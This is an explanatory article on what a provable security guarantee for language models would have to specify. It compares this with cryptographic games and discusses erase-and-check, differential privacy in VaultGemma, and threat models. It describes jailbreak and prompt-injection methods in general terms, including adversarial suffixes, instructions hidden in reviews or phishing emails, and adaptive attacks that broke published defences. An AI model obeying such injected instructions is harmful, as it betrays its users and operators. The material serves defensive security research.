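# What a provable security guarantee for a language model would need to state

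## What is a provable guarantee, and how does it differ from a good test result?

A provable security guarantee is a proved mathematical statement that no attacker of a stated kind can cause a stated bad event with more than a stated probability. Cryptographers have long worked with such guarantees. Language model developers mostly rely on tests instead, where a good result means that the attacks someone tried against the system failed.

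### Language models and the attacks on them

A language model works on tokens. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, as Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) explain in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the model produces a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities along the way. *Anchored Decoding* (2026), a paper about copyright risk, uses a formula equivalent to this one:

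p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt and y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the answer. A language model maps each prompt to a probability distribution over answers. The same prompt can produce a polite reply a thousand times and a disastrous one the next, so guarantees for these systems are usually probabilistic.

Suppose an online furniture shop puts a language model on its website to serve customers. The shop writes a system prompt, a set of instructions that the software places before every conversation, such as to be polite, answer questions about orders, and never promise a refund above the price paid. The model receives the system prompt and the customer's message as one run of tokens. The shop may also add a safety filter, a classifier that labels a prompt or an output as harmful or safe. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreak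 research, distinguishes filters that screen the message before it reaches the model from filters that check the answer before the customer sees it. The filter is often a language model too. In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) built one filter by instructing the general-purpose model Llama 2 to sort prompts into safe and harmful, and another by training a much smaller model, DistilBERT, on examples of both.

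Two kinds of attack matter here. In a jailbreak, the user gets the model to produce content that its developer meant it to refuse, as when a customer talks a shop's chatbot into writing instructions for a weapon. In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in material that the model reads, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. For example, somebody might plant a command in a product review that the chatbot loads while serving another customer. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre traces prompt injection to the way current models work, warning in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that they enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt. *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024), on the blog Schneier on Security, mentions a car dealership whose chatbot somebody tricked into a sale.

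### A list of failed attacks and a class of impossible ones

Suppose the furniture shop hires testers who send the chatbot 1,000 attack messages, and none succeeds. If the testers drew those messages at random from some large collection, the shop can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of the messages in that collection would work. This is useful to know, but it applies only to that collection. An attacker doesn't have to draw from it and will look for messages that work. The attacker has many texts to try, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ different texts of just 20 tokens.

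Edsger Dijkstra made the same point about hardware in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), using the example of a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit numbers. It has 2⁵⁴ possible inputs, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would take more than 10,000 years. Any feasible test therefore covers a negligible fraction of the cases and may miss whole classes of critical ones. Dijkstra concluded that testing can show the presence of bugs, "but never to show their absence". Language models also face people who search for inputs that make them fail, which the multiplier did not. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences and broke most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original papers for most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

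A good test result shows that the attacks tried did not succeed, while a proof shows that no attack in a defined class can succeed, including attacks nobody has invented yet. Nasr and colleagues note that formal definitions in computer security typically cover every attacker within some limit, usually a limit on computing power.

Reasoning from a mechanism's structure, as Dijkstra proposed, instead of treating it as a black box can settle 10⁹⁴ cases without trying them. The defence that Kumar and colleagues call erase-and-check is a simple example. Suppose an attacker appends up to 20 tokens of their choice to a harmful request to get it past a safety filter. Erase-and-check runs the filter on the full message, then on the message without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to 20. If the filter flags any of these versions, the procedure rejects the message. Whatever the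 attacker appended, one of the 21 versions is exactly the original request. This proves, without running any attacks, that if the filter flags the original request, erase-and-check rejects every extension of it by up to 20 tokens.

### The general form of a guarantee

Guarantees of this kind fit one template:

*For every attacker in class A, the probability of bad event B against system S is at most ε, given assumptions H, while S stays useful to degree u.*

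The furniture shop has to fill in all six letters before anyone can prove anything for it.

S is the system, which could be the language model alone or the model together with its system prompt, its filter, the settings for picking tokens and the code that pays out refunds. A proof applies only to S as defined, so a proof about the filter does not cover the whole chatbot, and a shop that switches to a newer model has a new S and may need a new proof.

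A is the class of attackers the guarantee covers. A larger class makes the guarantee stronger but harder to prove. "Anyone who can type 2,000 characters into the chat window" is one class, and "anyone who appends up to 20 tokens to a message from a fixed list" is a far smaller one. Neither includes a person who writes product reviews but never opens the chat window.

B, the bad event, has to be precise enough that one could check whether it happened, such as "the shop pays a customer more than the customer paid for the order" rather than "the chatbot misbehaves." The shop can easily get a strong result for this B. If the payment code rejects any refund above the recorded price, then ε is zero for every customer, whatever the model writes. But the payment code doesn't stop the chatbot from promising somebody €5,000 in writing. That is a different B, which is much harder to define and prevent.

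ε is the largest chance of success that the guarantee allows, and the shop needs to know what it is a chance *per*. One in a thousand per conversation sounds small. An attacker who succeeds at that rate and holds 1,000 independent conversations has a 63% chance of at least one success. Attackers can be far more patient than that: Nasr and colleagues put the cost of one well-known automated attack at 500 rounds of 512 queries, or 256,000 queries, to find a single string of 20 tokens.

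H is everything the proof assumes. For the refund guarantee, H includes the assumptions that money can only be paid out through the payment code, that the code runs as written, and that no customer can edit the recorded price. In cryptography, H often includes the assumption that some mathematical problem is hard to solve. If an assumption is false, the proof is still valid, but it no longer guarantees anything about the real system.

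The last letter, u, is the standard of service for honest customers, for instance that the chatbot resolves 95% of their questions. It is probably the hardest to define. Villa and colleagues imagine a user who asks an assistant about their next meeting and is told that it is the one after the current meeting, which is correct but useless. They argue that neither correctness nor usefulness has an algorithmic definition for systems with so many purposes. In their mathematics, they assume a yes-or-no test for acceptable answers and leave the system's designer to decide which answers pass. In practice, a shop would have people grade a sample of conversations.

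Erase-and-check with the Llama 2 filter is an example of a completed template. S is the filtering procedure, without the chatbot behind it. A contains everyone who appends at most 20 tokens to a harmful prompt, and B is the event that the procedure labels the result safe. For a prompt drawn at random from the collection of harmful prompts that Kumar and colleagues used, ε is 8%, because the filter recognises 92% of those prompts when they are unaltered. H includes the assumption that the harmful requests a real shop receives resemble that collection. For u, the procedure labelled 97% of safe prompts correctly.

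Both percentages come from testing. The researchers measured the 92% on plain prompts, and the theorem extends it to prompts with any suffix of up to 20 tokens, which no amount of testing could do. The 97% has no such guarantee, because the researchers did not try to certify that safe prompts stay safe under attack. They reasoned, sensibly, that few people want their harmless questions rejected.

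### How a correct proof can protect nobody

The letters in the template refer to a mathematical description, but customers use the shop's actual servers. Dijkstra wrote that anyone who proves a program correct for ideal arithmetic should not be amazed when it goes wrong on a machine with imperfect arithmetic. He proposed listing the machine properties that the proof relies on. He had learned this from a mistake his team made in building a programming system. The system treated two numbers as equal if they differed only in the last digit, so programmers could no longer conclude from a = b and b = c that a = c.

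The best-known case in security concerns WPA2, a Wi-Fi standard that has a handshake, in which a device and an access point agree on a key, and an encryption scheme that uses the key. Researchers had proved in 2005 that the handshake yields a strong secret key even if an attacker tampers with the messages. Others had proved the encryption secure as long as a counter value never repeats under the same key. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens found that an attacker who interferes with the radio link can make a device reinstall the same key, which resets the counter to zero and can expose the traffic. Both proofs appear to have been right. According to *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), a post on the blog Cryptography Engineering, apparently nobody had closely examined the two parts together. In terms of the template, each proof covered half of the real S, and the handshake could violate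 an assumption in the encryption proof's H.

A guarantee can also be stated for the wrong A. Much research on image classifiers deals with attackers who make tiny changes to a picture, and a common motivation is the danger that someone will subtly alter a stop sign to fool self-driving cars. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) points out that such a person could put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and always works. A proof that no small change to the pixels can alter the classifier's verdict would still be true, but it would not protect against either of these attacks.

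Something similar happens to erase-and-check when the attacker appends nothing. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested it with 100 jailbreak prompts on six openly available models. The prompts were fluent requests, many of them role-play, with the harmful intent running through the whole text, so there was no suffix to delete. The attacks succeeded 13.33% of the time on average without any defence and 13.16% with erase-and-check, whether the procedure could delete up to a tenth of the prompt or up to half. The averages are this close partly by luck, since the rate for IBM's Granite fell from 56% to 43% while the rate for one DeepSeek model rose from 0 to 11%. Still, the results show no sign of the protection that a reader of the theorem might have hoped for. They don't contradict the theorem, which covers only a recognisably harmful request plus a short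 suffix.

### The chatbot that refuses everything

Suppose the furniture shop replaces its chatbot with a program that answers every message with "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." No jailbreak or hidden instruction works on it, so ε is zero for any class of attackers and any bad event that consists of a harmful answer or action. The proof takes one line and needs almost no assumptions. If the shop's guarantee omits u, no chatbot can score better than this program, even though it never helps a customer.

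*Gandalf the Red* (2025), a paper on defences for applications built on language models, also notes that a defence that blocks all inputs has maximum security and no utility. The paper therefore scores a defence by a weighted sum, (1 − λ) × security + λ × utility, where the developer chooses λ between 0 and 1. With λ at zero, blocking everything is optimal. Erase-and-check's guarantee can also be met by blocking everything. If its filter flagged every text as harmful, the theorem would certify that it catches 100% of harmful prompts, for suffixes of any length, compared with 92% for the real filter. Only the separate measurement on safe prompts would reveal the problem, because the score there would drop from 97% to zero.

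Counting an unhelpful answer as a bad event closes the loophole if ε limits the total rate of bad events, but not if it limits only the harm that the attacker adds. Villa and colleagues define security in the second way, as the rate of unacceptable answers under attack minus the rate without an attack. A chatbot that already fails every customer cannot do worse under attack, so it gets a perfect security score. Their framework rules out such a chatbot through a second requirement, completeness, which sets how often the system must give acceptable answers when nobody is attacking it.

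## How does cryptography state a security guarantee?

An encryption scheme that throws each message away and sends random bits instead leaks nothing, but it is useless to the recipient, like a chatbot that refuses everything. Cryptographers exclude such schemes with a separate requirement called correctness. An encryption scheme has procedures for generating a secret key, encrypting with it and decrypting with it, and the scheme is correct if decryption always returns the original message. Correctness is separate enough from security that cryptographers sometimes find it useful to analyse schemes that lack it, as Bellare and Rogaway remark in *Symmetric Encryption*.

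Security is harder to define. A scheme is clearly insecure if an eavesdropper can work out the key, but Bellare and Rogaway point out that a scheme can protect its key and still reveal messages, or hide a message as a whole and still reveal part of it. In their example, an investor sends a broker a row of bits, one per stock, with 1 for "buy". An eavesdropper who learns only the first bit knows whether the investor is buying the first stock, and one who learns only the sum of the bits knows how many stocks the investor is buying. No list of such leaks could be complete, so cryptographers define security with a game instead.

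### A coin and two messages

The standard game for encryption has the unwieldy name "indistinguishability under chosen-plaintext attack". The players are an attacker and a challenger, who runs the encryption scheme honestly. Garg (2026), in *Private-Key Cryptography*, gives steps equivalent to these:

1. The challenger generates a secret key and flips a fair coin.
2. The attacker sends the challenger any messages they like and receives the encryptions.
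3. The attacker submits two messages of equal length, m₀ and m₁. The challenger encrypts m₀ if the coin came up heads and m₁ if it came up tails, and sends back the result.
4. The attacker may request more encryptions, as in step 2.
5. The attacker guesses how the coin fell, and wins if the guess is right.

The encryption service in steps 2 and 4 is an oracle, something that answers the attacker's queries without revealing how it works. It represents the influence real attackers have over what their victims encrypt. For instance, anybody who writes to the furniture shop knows some of the text in the shop's encrypted backups.

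This one guess covers every possible leak. If a scheme leaked the first bit of every message, the attacker could submit two messages with different first bits and win every time. The same method works for the sum of the bits or anything else that leaks.

Since a blind guess wins half the time, cryptographers measure an attacker by the advantage, which Garg defines as the distance between the probability of winning and ½. An attacker who wins 51% of the time has an advantage of 0.01. Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022), in *Let the Privacy Games Begin!*, a survey of such games for machine learning, use a scale from 0 to 1:

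advantage = (probability of winning − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

On this scale, the same attacker has an advantage of 0.02. The scale subtracts a baseline because raw success rates can mislead. For example, an attacker who guesses a personal attribute with only one possible value is always right but learns nothing.

Under this game, an encryption scheme that always turns the same message into the same ciphertext is insecure. The attacker asks for the encryption of m₀ in step 2, submits m₀ and m₁ in step 3, and checks whether the same ciphertext comes back. Correctness guarantees that m₁ would have produced a different one, so the attacker always wins. Bellare and Rogaway illustrate the danger with a missile command centre that only ever sends "fire" or "don't fire". An eavesdropper who sees a missile take off after one ciphertext can read every later message. Encryption therefore needs fresh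 randomness, or something else that changes each time, such as a counter.

The two messages must be the same length because practical encryption doesn't hide how long a message is. Without this rule, an attacker could always win by submitting a single word and an entire novel. A stronger version of the game also lets the attacker have any ciphertext decrypted except the one from step 3. The guarantee doesn't cover what these rules exclude, so anyone who needs to hide the length of their messages has to do so by other means.

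### Efficient attackers and hard problems

An attacker with unlimited time could try every key, and even one with little time might guess the right key by luck. Garg (2026), in *Mathematical Foundations*, explains that modern definitions of security therefore cover only efficient attackers and allow them a negligible chance of success. Without these two concessions, cryptographers would need schemes like the one-time pad, which uses up a key as long as the messages.

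Both terms have exact definitions that depend on a security parameter n, usually the key length in bits. An efficient attacker is a program, possibly randomized, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A probability is negligible if, as n grows, it eventually falls below each of 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and so on. For example, 2⁻ⁿ is negligible, but 1/n¹⁰ is not. Under these definitions, an efficient attacker who repeats an attack with a negligible chance of success still has only a negligible chance overall.

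Cryptographers use a reduction to prove that every efficient attacker fails. They show that any successful attacker would also solve a problem they believe to be hard. Garg's example uses a pseudorandom function F, a function with a secret key whose outputs no efficient program can tell apart from random ones. To encrypt a message of n bits, the sender picks a fresh random string r, computes F(r), and flips each bit of the message where F(r) has a 1. The sender transmits r along with the result. The recipient, who has the key, computes the same F(r) and flips the bits back.

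Suppose an attacker wins the game against this scheme with advantage a. Garg uses the attacker in a second program that must determine whether a sealed box computes F or a random function. This program plays the challenger, but it gets each mask by sending r to the box instead of computing F(r).

If the box computes F, the attacker is playing the real game and wins with probability ½ + a. If the box is random, the mask in step 3 is random too and hides the message completely, unless the same r also came up in one of the attacker's q other requests, which happens with probability at most q/2ⁿ. The attacker's chance of winning is therefore at least a − q/2ⁿ higher with F than with a random function, and the second program can tell the boxes apart by watching how often the attacker wins. If no efficient program can do that, a must be negligible, however the attacker works.

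The guarantee still depends on the assumption that F is pseudorandom, and nobody has proved that pseudorandom functions exist. Security is only as good as the assumptions behind it (Garg 2026, *One-Way Functions*). In practice, cryptographers use functions that many experts have tried and failed to break.

A statement about all sufficiently large n also doesn't show how much data the furniture shop can safely encrypt, which requires concrete numbers. Bellare's lecture slides give a concrete bound for counter mode, which extends Garg's scheme to long messages by masking one block after another. Unless the attacker can break the underlying cipher, the advantage is at most about σ²/2ⁿ, where σ is the number of blocks encrypted and n is now the block length. For AES, a widely used cipher with 128-bit blocks, the bound is about one in 280 trillion after 2⁴⁰ blocks, or about 18 terabytes. It reaches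 1 at 2⁶⁴ blocks and no longer guarantees any security.

### The guarantee that VaultGemma carries

At least one language model already comes with a guarantee of this kind, though for its training data and not for its behaviour. Language models can repeat passages from their training data word for word, including personal details. Differential privacy limits how much any single record in a dataset can influence the result of a computation, such as a trained model. Vadhan (2017), in *The Complexity of Differential Privacy*, defines it for a randomised procedure M and any two datasets x and x′ that differ in one record. For every set T of possible results,

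Pr[M(x) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ T] + δ

This ε limits the factor by which one record can change the probability of any outcome, and δ is a small allowance for outcomes where that limit fails. The ε in the template is a different quantity.

Salem and colleagues turn the definition into a game. The attacker chooses all the training records but one, and two candidates for the last place. The challenger flips a coin to pick a candidate, trains the model on the full set and gives it to the attacker, who guesses which candidate was added. This attacker is far stronger than the one in the encryption game, with unlimited computing power and knowledge of every other record. The guarantee also doesn't assume that any problem is hard to compute. The inequality above implies that the attacker wins with probability at most (e^ε + δ)/(1 + e^ε). For ε = 0.1, a value Vadhan gives as typical, and negligible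 δ, this bound is 52.5%.

In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion parameters trained from scratch with differential privacy. In each of 100,000 training steps, the training program drew about 518,000 pieces of text, worked out how each one would change the model, capped the size of each change, and added random noise to the total. The technical report *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) gives the guarantee as ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens.

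An ε of 2 looks like a weak guarantee in the game. Their version of the definition compares training on a sequence with training on a blank in its place, and an attacker trying to tell these cases apart could win up to 88% of the time. In the game of Salem and colleagues, one real sequence replaces another. The bound there is 98%, because each sequence is one step from the blank and the two are therefore two steps apart.

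But an attacker who already knows both candidates has little left to find out. The guarantee is strong for a secret such as a random six-digit code that appears in exactly one training sequence. Without the model, a single guess has a one-in-a-million chance of being right. With the model's weights and unlimited computing power, the chance is at most e² times as high, or about 7.4 in a million.

Vadhan requires δ to be far smaller than 1 divided by the number of records, because otherwise a procedure could publish one random record in full and still meet the guarantee, since each record would have only a small probability of exposure. VaultGemma's dataset has 13 trillion tokens, or very roughly 13 billion sequences, so its δ is about the size that Vadhan warns against. Training with random noise doesn't publish records this way, but the values of ε and δ alone would not rule out a procedure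 that did.

The choice of protected unit matters more. The guarantee covers one sequence, not one document, person or fact. Google's software splits long documents into several sequences and packs short ones together. It may also include the same document up to seven times, and Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues count each copy as a separate unit. Sinha and McKenna (2025) write on Google's research blog that VaultGemma essentially doesn't learn a fact that occurs in a single sequence, but can generally provide one that occurs in many. They add that protecting each user's data as a whole would be better where developers can tell which data belongs to which user.

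A result on groups of records in Vadhan's tutorial shows how quickly the protection weakens when a secret is repeated. If the secret appears in k sequences, kε replaces ε, and δ also grows. For the six-digit code, the bound on guessing it rises from 7.4 in a million to about 0.04% if it appears in three sequences and 2.2% if it appears in five. The bound exceeds 100% at seven sequences, which is the number of times a document may occur. Beyond twelve, the guarantee sets no limit on the chance of guessing any secret, even with the sharper constant from Vadhan's *Errata* (2017).

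Test results are consistent with this. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues gave VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of about a million samples from its training data, checked whether it produced the next 50, and found no memorised text. Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, ran a similar test on 14,460 passages that each occur at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of training text. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma2-2B, a larger Google model trained without differential privacy. The researchers could not check how often these passages occur in VaultGemma's own training data, but frequent repetition is the likely explanation, and the guarantee doesn't rule out memorising text that is repeated often.

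### A game for any language model

VaultGemma's guarantee doesn't stop anyone from jailbreaking it. Villa and colleagues, whose notion of completeness came up earlier, propose a game that covers jailbreaks, prompt injection and tampering with training data together. The attacker's powers depend on four flags, which the analyst switches on or off. The game proceeds as follows:

1. In each round of training, the challenger collects a set of training data. With the flag *see_model*, the attacker sees the model as it stands. With *inject_learn*, the attacker can replace the training data. The challenger then trains the model.
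2. After the last round, *see_model* gives the attacker the finished model, and *black_box* gives them an oracle that answers queries to it.
3. The attacker chooses a prompt. With *inject_infer*, they also choose the context, which means everything else the model reads, such as the system prompt and retrieved documents. Without this flag the context is empty.
4. The model produces a result. The attacker wins if the result is unacceptable and the win is not trivial.

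Two yes-or-no tests decide step 4. The first, φ, takes the prompt, the context and the result, and accepts the result if it is correct, useful and harmless. The second, ψ, takes the record of the whole game and rules out trivial wins, much as the rule about equal lengths does for encryption. For example, an attacker who has trained the model to claim that elephants can fly doesn't win when the model claims it. An attacker who can't touch the training data has no trivial wins, so ψ isn't needed.

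Villa and colleagues call a system p-complete if its results pass φ with probability at least p for any efficient way of choosing the prompt and context without access to the model. The attacker's advantage is the extra failure that an attack causes:

advantage = Pr[attacker wins] − (1 − p)

Suppose the furniture shop's chatbot is 0.95-complete and an attacker gets unacceptable answers 30% of the time. The attacker's advantage is 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25. For a given set of flags, the system is ε-secure if no efficient attacker has an advantage above ε.

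Completeness must hold for any efficient way of choosing the prompt, including always typing in the same well-known jailbreak. The procedure that picks the prompt also has access to the training sources, so it can train a copy of the model and search it for weaknesses. Villa and colleagues point out that the completeness game is the security game with only *inject_infer* switched on. An attacker with only that flag can therefore never have a positive advantage, however bad the chatbot is. If one fixed jailbreak always works, then p is zero, and the chatbot gets the same perfect security score as one that fails every customer. A shop should instead look at ε + (1 − p), which limits the total rate of unacceptable answers under attack. Alternatively, it could define p over the questions that honest customers ask.

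The flag for the context is also too coarse for the shop. An attacker who plants a product review controls only one part of the context, while the shop controls the system prompt and an honest customer writes the question. In the game, the attacker always writes the prompt and, if the flag is set, controls the whole context. If the flag is not set, there is no context. A guarantee against an attacker who can delete the shop's own instructions would be very strong, but it is hard to see how a shop could get one.

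The most practical part of the framework is a theorem about combining two models. A generating model drafts an answer, and a checking model accepts or rejects it. If the checker accepts, the user gets the draft, and otherwise the user gets an empty answer. Say the generator is responsible for usefulness and the checker for harmlessness. If their completeness levels are p₁ and p₂, Villa and colleagues derive p ≥ p₁ + p₂ − 1 for the pair, so two models at 0.95 give at least 0.90. For security they obtain

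ε = ε₁ + ε₂ + p − p₁ − p₂ + 1

This means that the pair's total failure rate under attack is at most the sum of the two models' total failure rates. If each model is 0.95-complete and 0.02-secure, each fails at most 7% of the time under attack, and the pair fails at most 14% of the time.

The proof attributes every failure of the pair to a failure of one of the two models, but the pair can fail when neither model does. A generator's drafts might always be helpful but always include another customer's address, and the checker might notice every time. Each model does its own job perfectly, so p₁ and p₂ are both 1, and the theorem gives the pair a completeness of 1. Yet every customer receives an empty answer. The better repair is to add a third term for how often the generator's drafts are harmful. Counting empty answers as acceptable would also repair the theorem, but a chatbot that refuses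 everything would then qualify again. The original reasoning does hold for bad answers that reach the customer, because a harmful draft gets through only if the checker makes a mistake.

### What is missing compared with encryption

In the encryption game, the challenger flipped the coin, so it can check whether the attacker guessed right. Nobody can carry out this check in the game of Villa and colleagues. They write that φ "is **not** implementable", which is plainly true for a word like "harmless". Grading a sample of answers gives only an estimate of φ.

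This affects proofs as well as measurements. Garg's reduction works only because the second program can check whether the attacker won. The composition theorem doesn't need such a check because its proof only passes the attacker's prompts to the two models.

Some bad events can be identified without a judgement about harm. *Security, Privacy, and Provenance for Generative AI*, a Berkeley dissertation, describes a game in which a model holds a secret in its context and an attacker tries to infer something about it from the outputs. Whoever set the secret can score the guess exactly. Commercial models leaked widely in this game, and more capable models leaked more. The game gives a measurement with a clear meaning, but nobody has a corresponding guarantee.

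The lack of a hard problem is more serious. The chain of reductions for encryption ends in a function that experts have failed to break, but the composition theorem for language models assumes that both models are secure, and nothing comparable supports that assumption. Nobody knows of a hard mathematical problem that an attacker would have to solve to make a typical chatbot misbehave. There is also no secret key, and anyone who has the model's parameters can search for prompts that make it misbehave. The values of ε₁ and ε₂ would have to come from tests. So far, researchers have mostly used hardness assumptions in this area to prove limits on what filters can do.

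### Does private training rule out learning?

Villa and colleagues also argue that keeping training data confidential conflicts with completeness. Their proof considers a model that learns to tell cats from dogs from n labelled pictures. Suppose no attacker in the differential privacy game has an advantage above ε, now measured as the distance from ½. Swapping the label on one picture can then change the probability of any particular answer by at most 2ε. Swap the labels one at a time until every cat is a "dog" and every dog a "cat". A good model should now give the opposite answers, but its behaviour can have changed by at most 2nε in total. If the training method has no built-in preference for either name, its completeness is at most

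½ + nε

With a negligible ε, as in encryption, the model does hardly better than flipping a coin.

The proof is sound, but it limits completeness only when ε is below 1/(2n). With 1,000 pictures and an advantage of 0.001, the formula gives a limit of 1.5, which rules nothing out because completeness can't exceed 1. For VaultGemma, with its billions of sequences, the formula gives a limit in the billions.

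Specialists in differential privacy have long known this argument but drew a different conclusion from it. Vadhan uses the same step-by-step replacement to show that a purely additive limit on each record's influence is either too strict to allow any useful result or too loose to protect anyone. This is one reason the definition of differential privacy limits a ratio of probabilities, and why Vadhan recommends a small but not negligible ε.

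Researchers can learn from a dataset without learning much from any one record. Suppose a hospital wants to publish the share of its 10,000 patients who smoke. It can add enough noise for ε = 0.1, and by Vadhan's formulas the published figure will still be within 0.3 percentage points of the true one 95% of the time. Researchers can also learn from private data that smoking is associated with lung cancer. That tells them something about every smoker, including people who were never in the dataset, and differential privacy is designed to permit this.

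As an alternative, Villa and colleagues suggest removing confidential records before training, treating them differently, or making φ reject answers that reveal them. They acknowledge that someone first has to identify what is confidential, which is another classification problem. Differential privacy avoids that problem by protecting every record equally, but it lowers the model's quality. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, VaultGemma scored 11%, against 40% for Gemma 3 1B, a model of the same size trained without differential privacy, and 6% for the slightly larger GPT-2. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues estimate that private training currently produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from five years earlier.

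## What must a guarantee say about the attacker?

The rules of the encryption game specify almost everything about the attacker: what they may submit, what they get back and how much computing they can do. Chatbots have no agreed rules, so anyone who wants to prove something about one has to write a threat model, which describes what the attacker controls, knows, can compute and wants. The attacker wants to cause the bad event B in the template. The rest of the threat model has six items: which text the attacker writes, where they start, what they know, how much computing power they have, how many attempts they get, and whether an attempt may depend on earlier answers. Changing any one of these can make a true guarantee false. The flags in Villa and colleagues' game specify the first and third items coarsely and leave the number of attempts unspecified.

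### The attacker's text and starting point

Suppose the furniture shop deletes every web link from the messages that customers type. It can then guarantee, with ε equal to zero, that an attacker who types into the chat window cannot send the model a link. But product reviews reach the model by another route, so an attacker who writes a review can send it a link, even though the shop's system is the same.

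Researchers differ on what the attacker can control. *DoubtProbe* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a jailbreak defence, lets the attacker write the whole prompt but excludes instructions that arrive through retrieved documents or tools. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report on a public competition whose rules let attackers write only text inside the emails, documents or code that a model reads. Xu and colleagues exclude pre-filling, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer. They also exclude attackers who alter the training data; a guarantee against those attackers needs a different kind of proof.

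The ε of 8% for erase-and-check assumes that the harmful request is drawn at random. An attacker who is allowed to choose the request will pick one that the filter misses. The attack then works every time without a suffix, unless a shortened version of the request triggers the filter, so ε can rise from 8% to 100%.

Gilmer and colleagues describe an attacker who makes even less effort, submitting a random starting point unchanged and hoping that the classifier gets it wrong. Every defence they surveyed was vulnerable to this "test set attack", because every one made some errors on ordinary test data. Several defences had increased those errors in exchange for resistance to small changes.

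### Which restrictions do real attackers face?

Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers into five classes by how freely they can choose the input, from the most restricted to the least:

| Class | Starting point | Restriction | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | Given | No human can detect the change | None found |
| Content-preserving change | Given | The content survives | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright detector |
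| Non-suspicious input | Free | A human would take it for a real input | A voicemail that gives orders to a voice assistant |
| Content-constrained input | Free | The input carries a certain payload | Spam that has to deliver its advertisement |
| Unconstrained input | Free | None | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

They ask anyone who studies one of these classes for security reasons to give at least one convincing example of a real attacker who fits it. They could not find one for the first class. Subtlety often helps an attacker, but someone who can't make an invisible change will usually settle for a visible one. The people watching the pirated boxing match, for instance, don't mind if the picture is cropped. Yet well over fifty papers used rules close to the first class, with a random starting point and a limit on the numerical size of the change.

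A user who wants to jailbreak the shop's chatbot belongs in the fourth class. The user can word the message in any way, as long as the answer serves their purpose, and there is usually no human reader who might become suspicious. Xu and colleagues therefore compare the model's answer with the harmful request the attacker had in mind rather than with the prompt the attacker sent, which may look quite different. A user who would be happy with any embarrassing screenshot belongs in the fifth class.

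Neither user has to stick to adding a short suffix, the only kind of attack that the theorem about erase-and-check covers.

Someone who sends a malicious email has less freedom. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails designed to manipulate both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. The visible part of such an email has to look genuine, as in the third class, and the email also has to carry its payload, as in the fourth. The hidden instructions can take any form, since the recipient never sees them. The attacker controls neither the system prompt nor the user's question, and may never see the assistant's answer. Real examples of this attacker are easy to find. Touil (2026), in *Microsoft*, reports that the company's security product Defender caught almost 10,000 prompt injection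 attempts by email in four weeks.

### What the attacker knows and can compute

A filter might save time by reading only nine of the ten sentences in a message, chosen at random, and flagging any harmful sentence among them. An attacker who hides one harmful sentence among nine harmless ones has a 10% chance of getting it through, even with a copy of the filter's code. But if the filter's operator restarts the random number generator from the same seed every morning and the attacker learns the seed, the attacker can put the harmful sentence where the filter won't look and succeed every time.

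Security researchers usually assume that the attacker knows the design and lacks only specific secrets, such as keys or random numbers. Nasr and colleagues trace this principle to Auguste Kerckhoffs's writing in 1883. For language models, they distinguish three levels of access: the attacker may have the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), see the scores the model gives to possible tokens, or see only the text it writes. Someone with the weights can rehearse an attack in private, so limiting the number of messages to the shop's chatbot offers little protection.

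Defences often rely on the attacker knowing less than this. *AlcaTRAz* (Reš, Kaška and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence that inserts punctuation into every prompt according to one fixed rule. The paper distinguishes attackers who are unaware of the defence, those who know it exists and those who know the exact rule. It tests only the first kind, for whom the most common severity score of an answer fell from 10 to 2 on a scale from 0 to 10. It claims no protection against the third kind. Since the rule is the same for all prompts, a single leak would reveal it to every attacker.

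Nasr and colleagues measured how much such a change can matter. One defence they tested marks the trusted parts of a prompt, and another repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks from a benchmark succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, while a search adapted to each defence succeeded more than 95% of the time. The search also had far more attempts, so knowledge of the defence explains only part of the difference.

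The order of moves matters for the same reason. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a defender has a large advantage if the attacker must move first, because the defender can then collect the attacks and train on them. A shop that publishes a guarantee has moved first, so A should include people who have read the proof.

The attacker's computing power can be decisive too. Suppose the shop's staff unlock large refunds with a random 12-digit code, and an attacker has stolen a file that lets them check a million guesses a second on their own computer. In a day they can try 86.4 billion of the trillion codes, so they have an 8.6% chance of finding the right one. With twelve such computers they are certain to find it within a day. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence isn't secure in the cryptographic sense if a cluster of graphics processors can beat it in 24 hours. The theorem about erase-and-check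 holds however much computing power the attacker has, because it covers every short suffix.

### How small probabilities add up

If every attempt succeeds independently with probability ε, the chance of at least one success in q attempts is

1 − (1 − ε)^q

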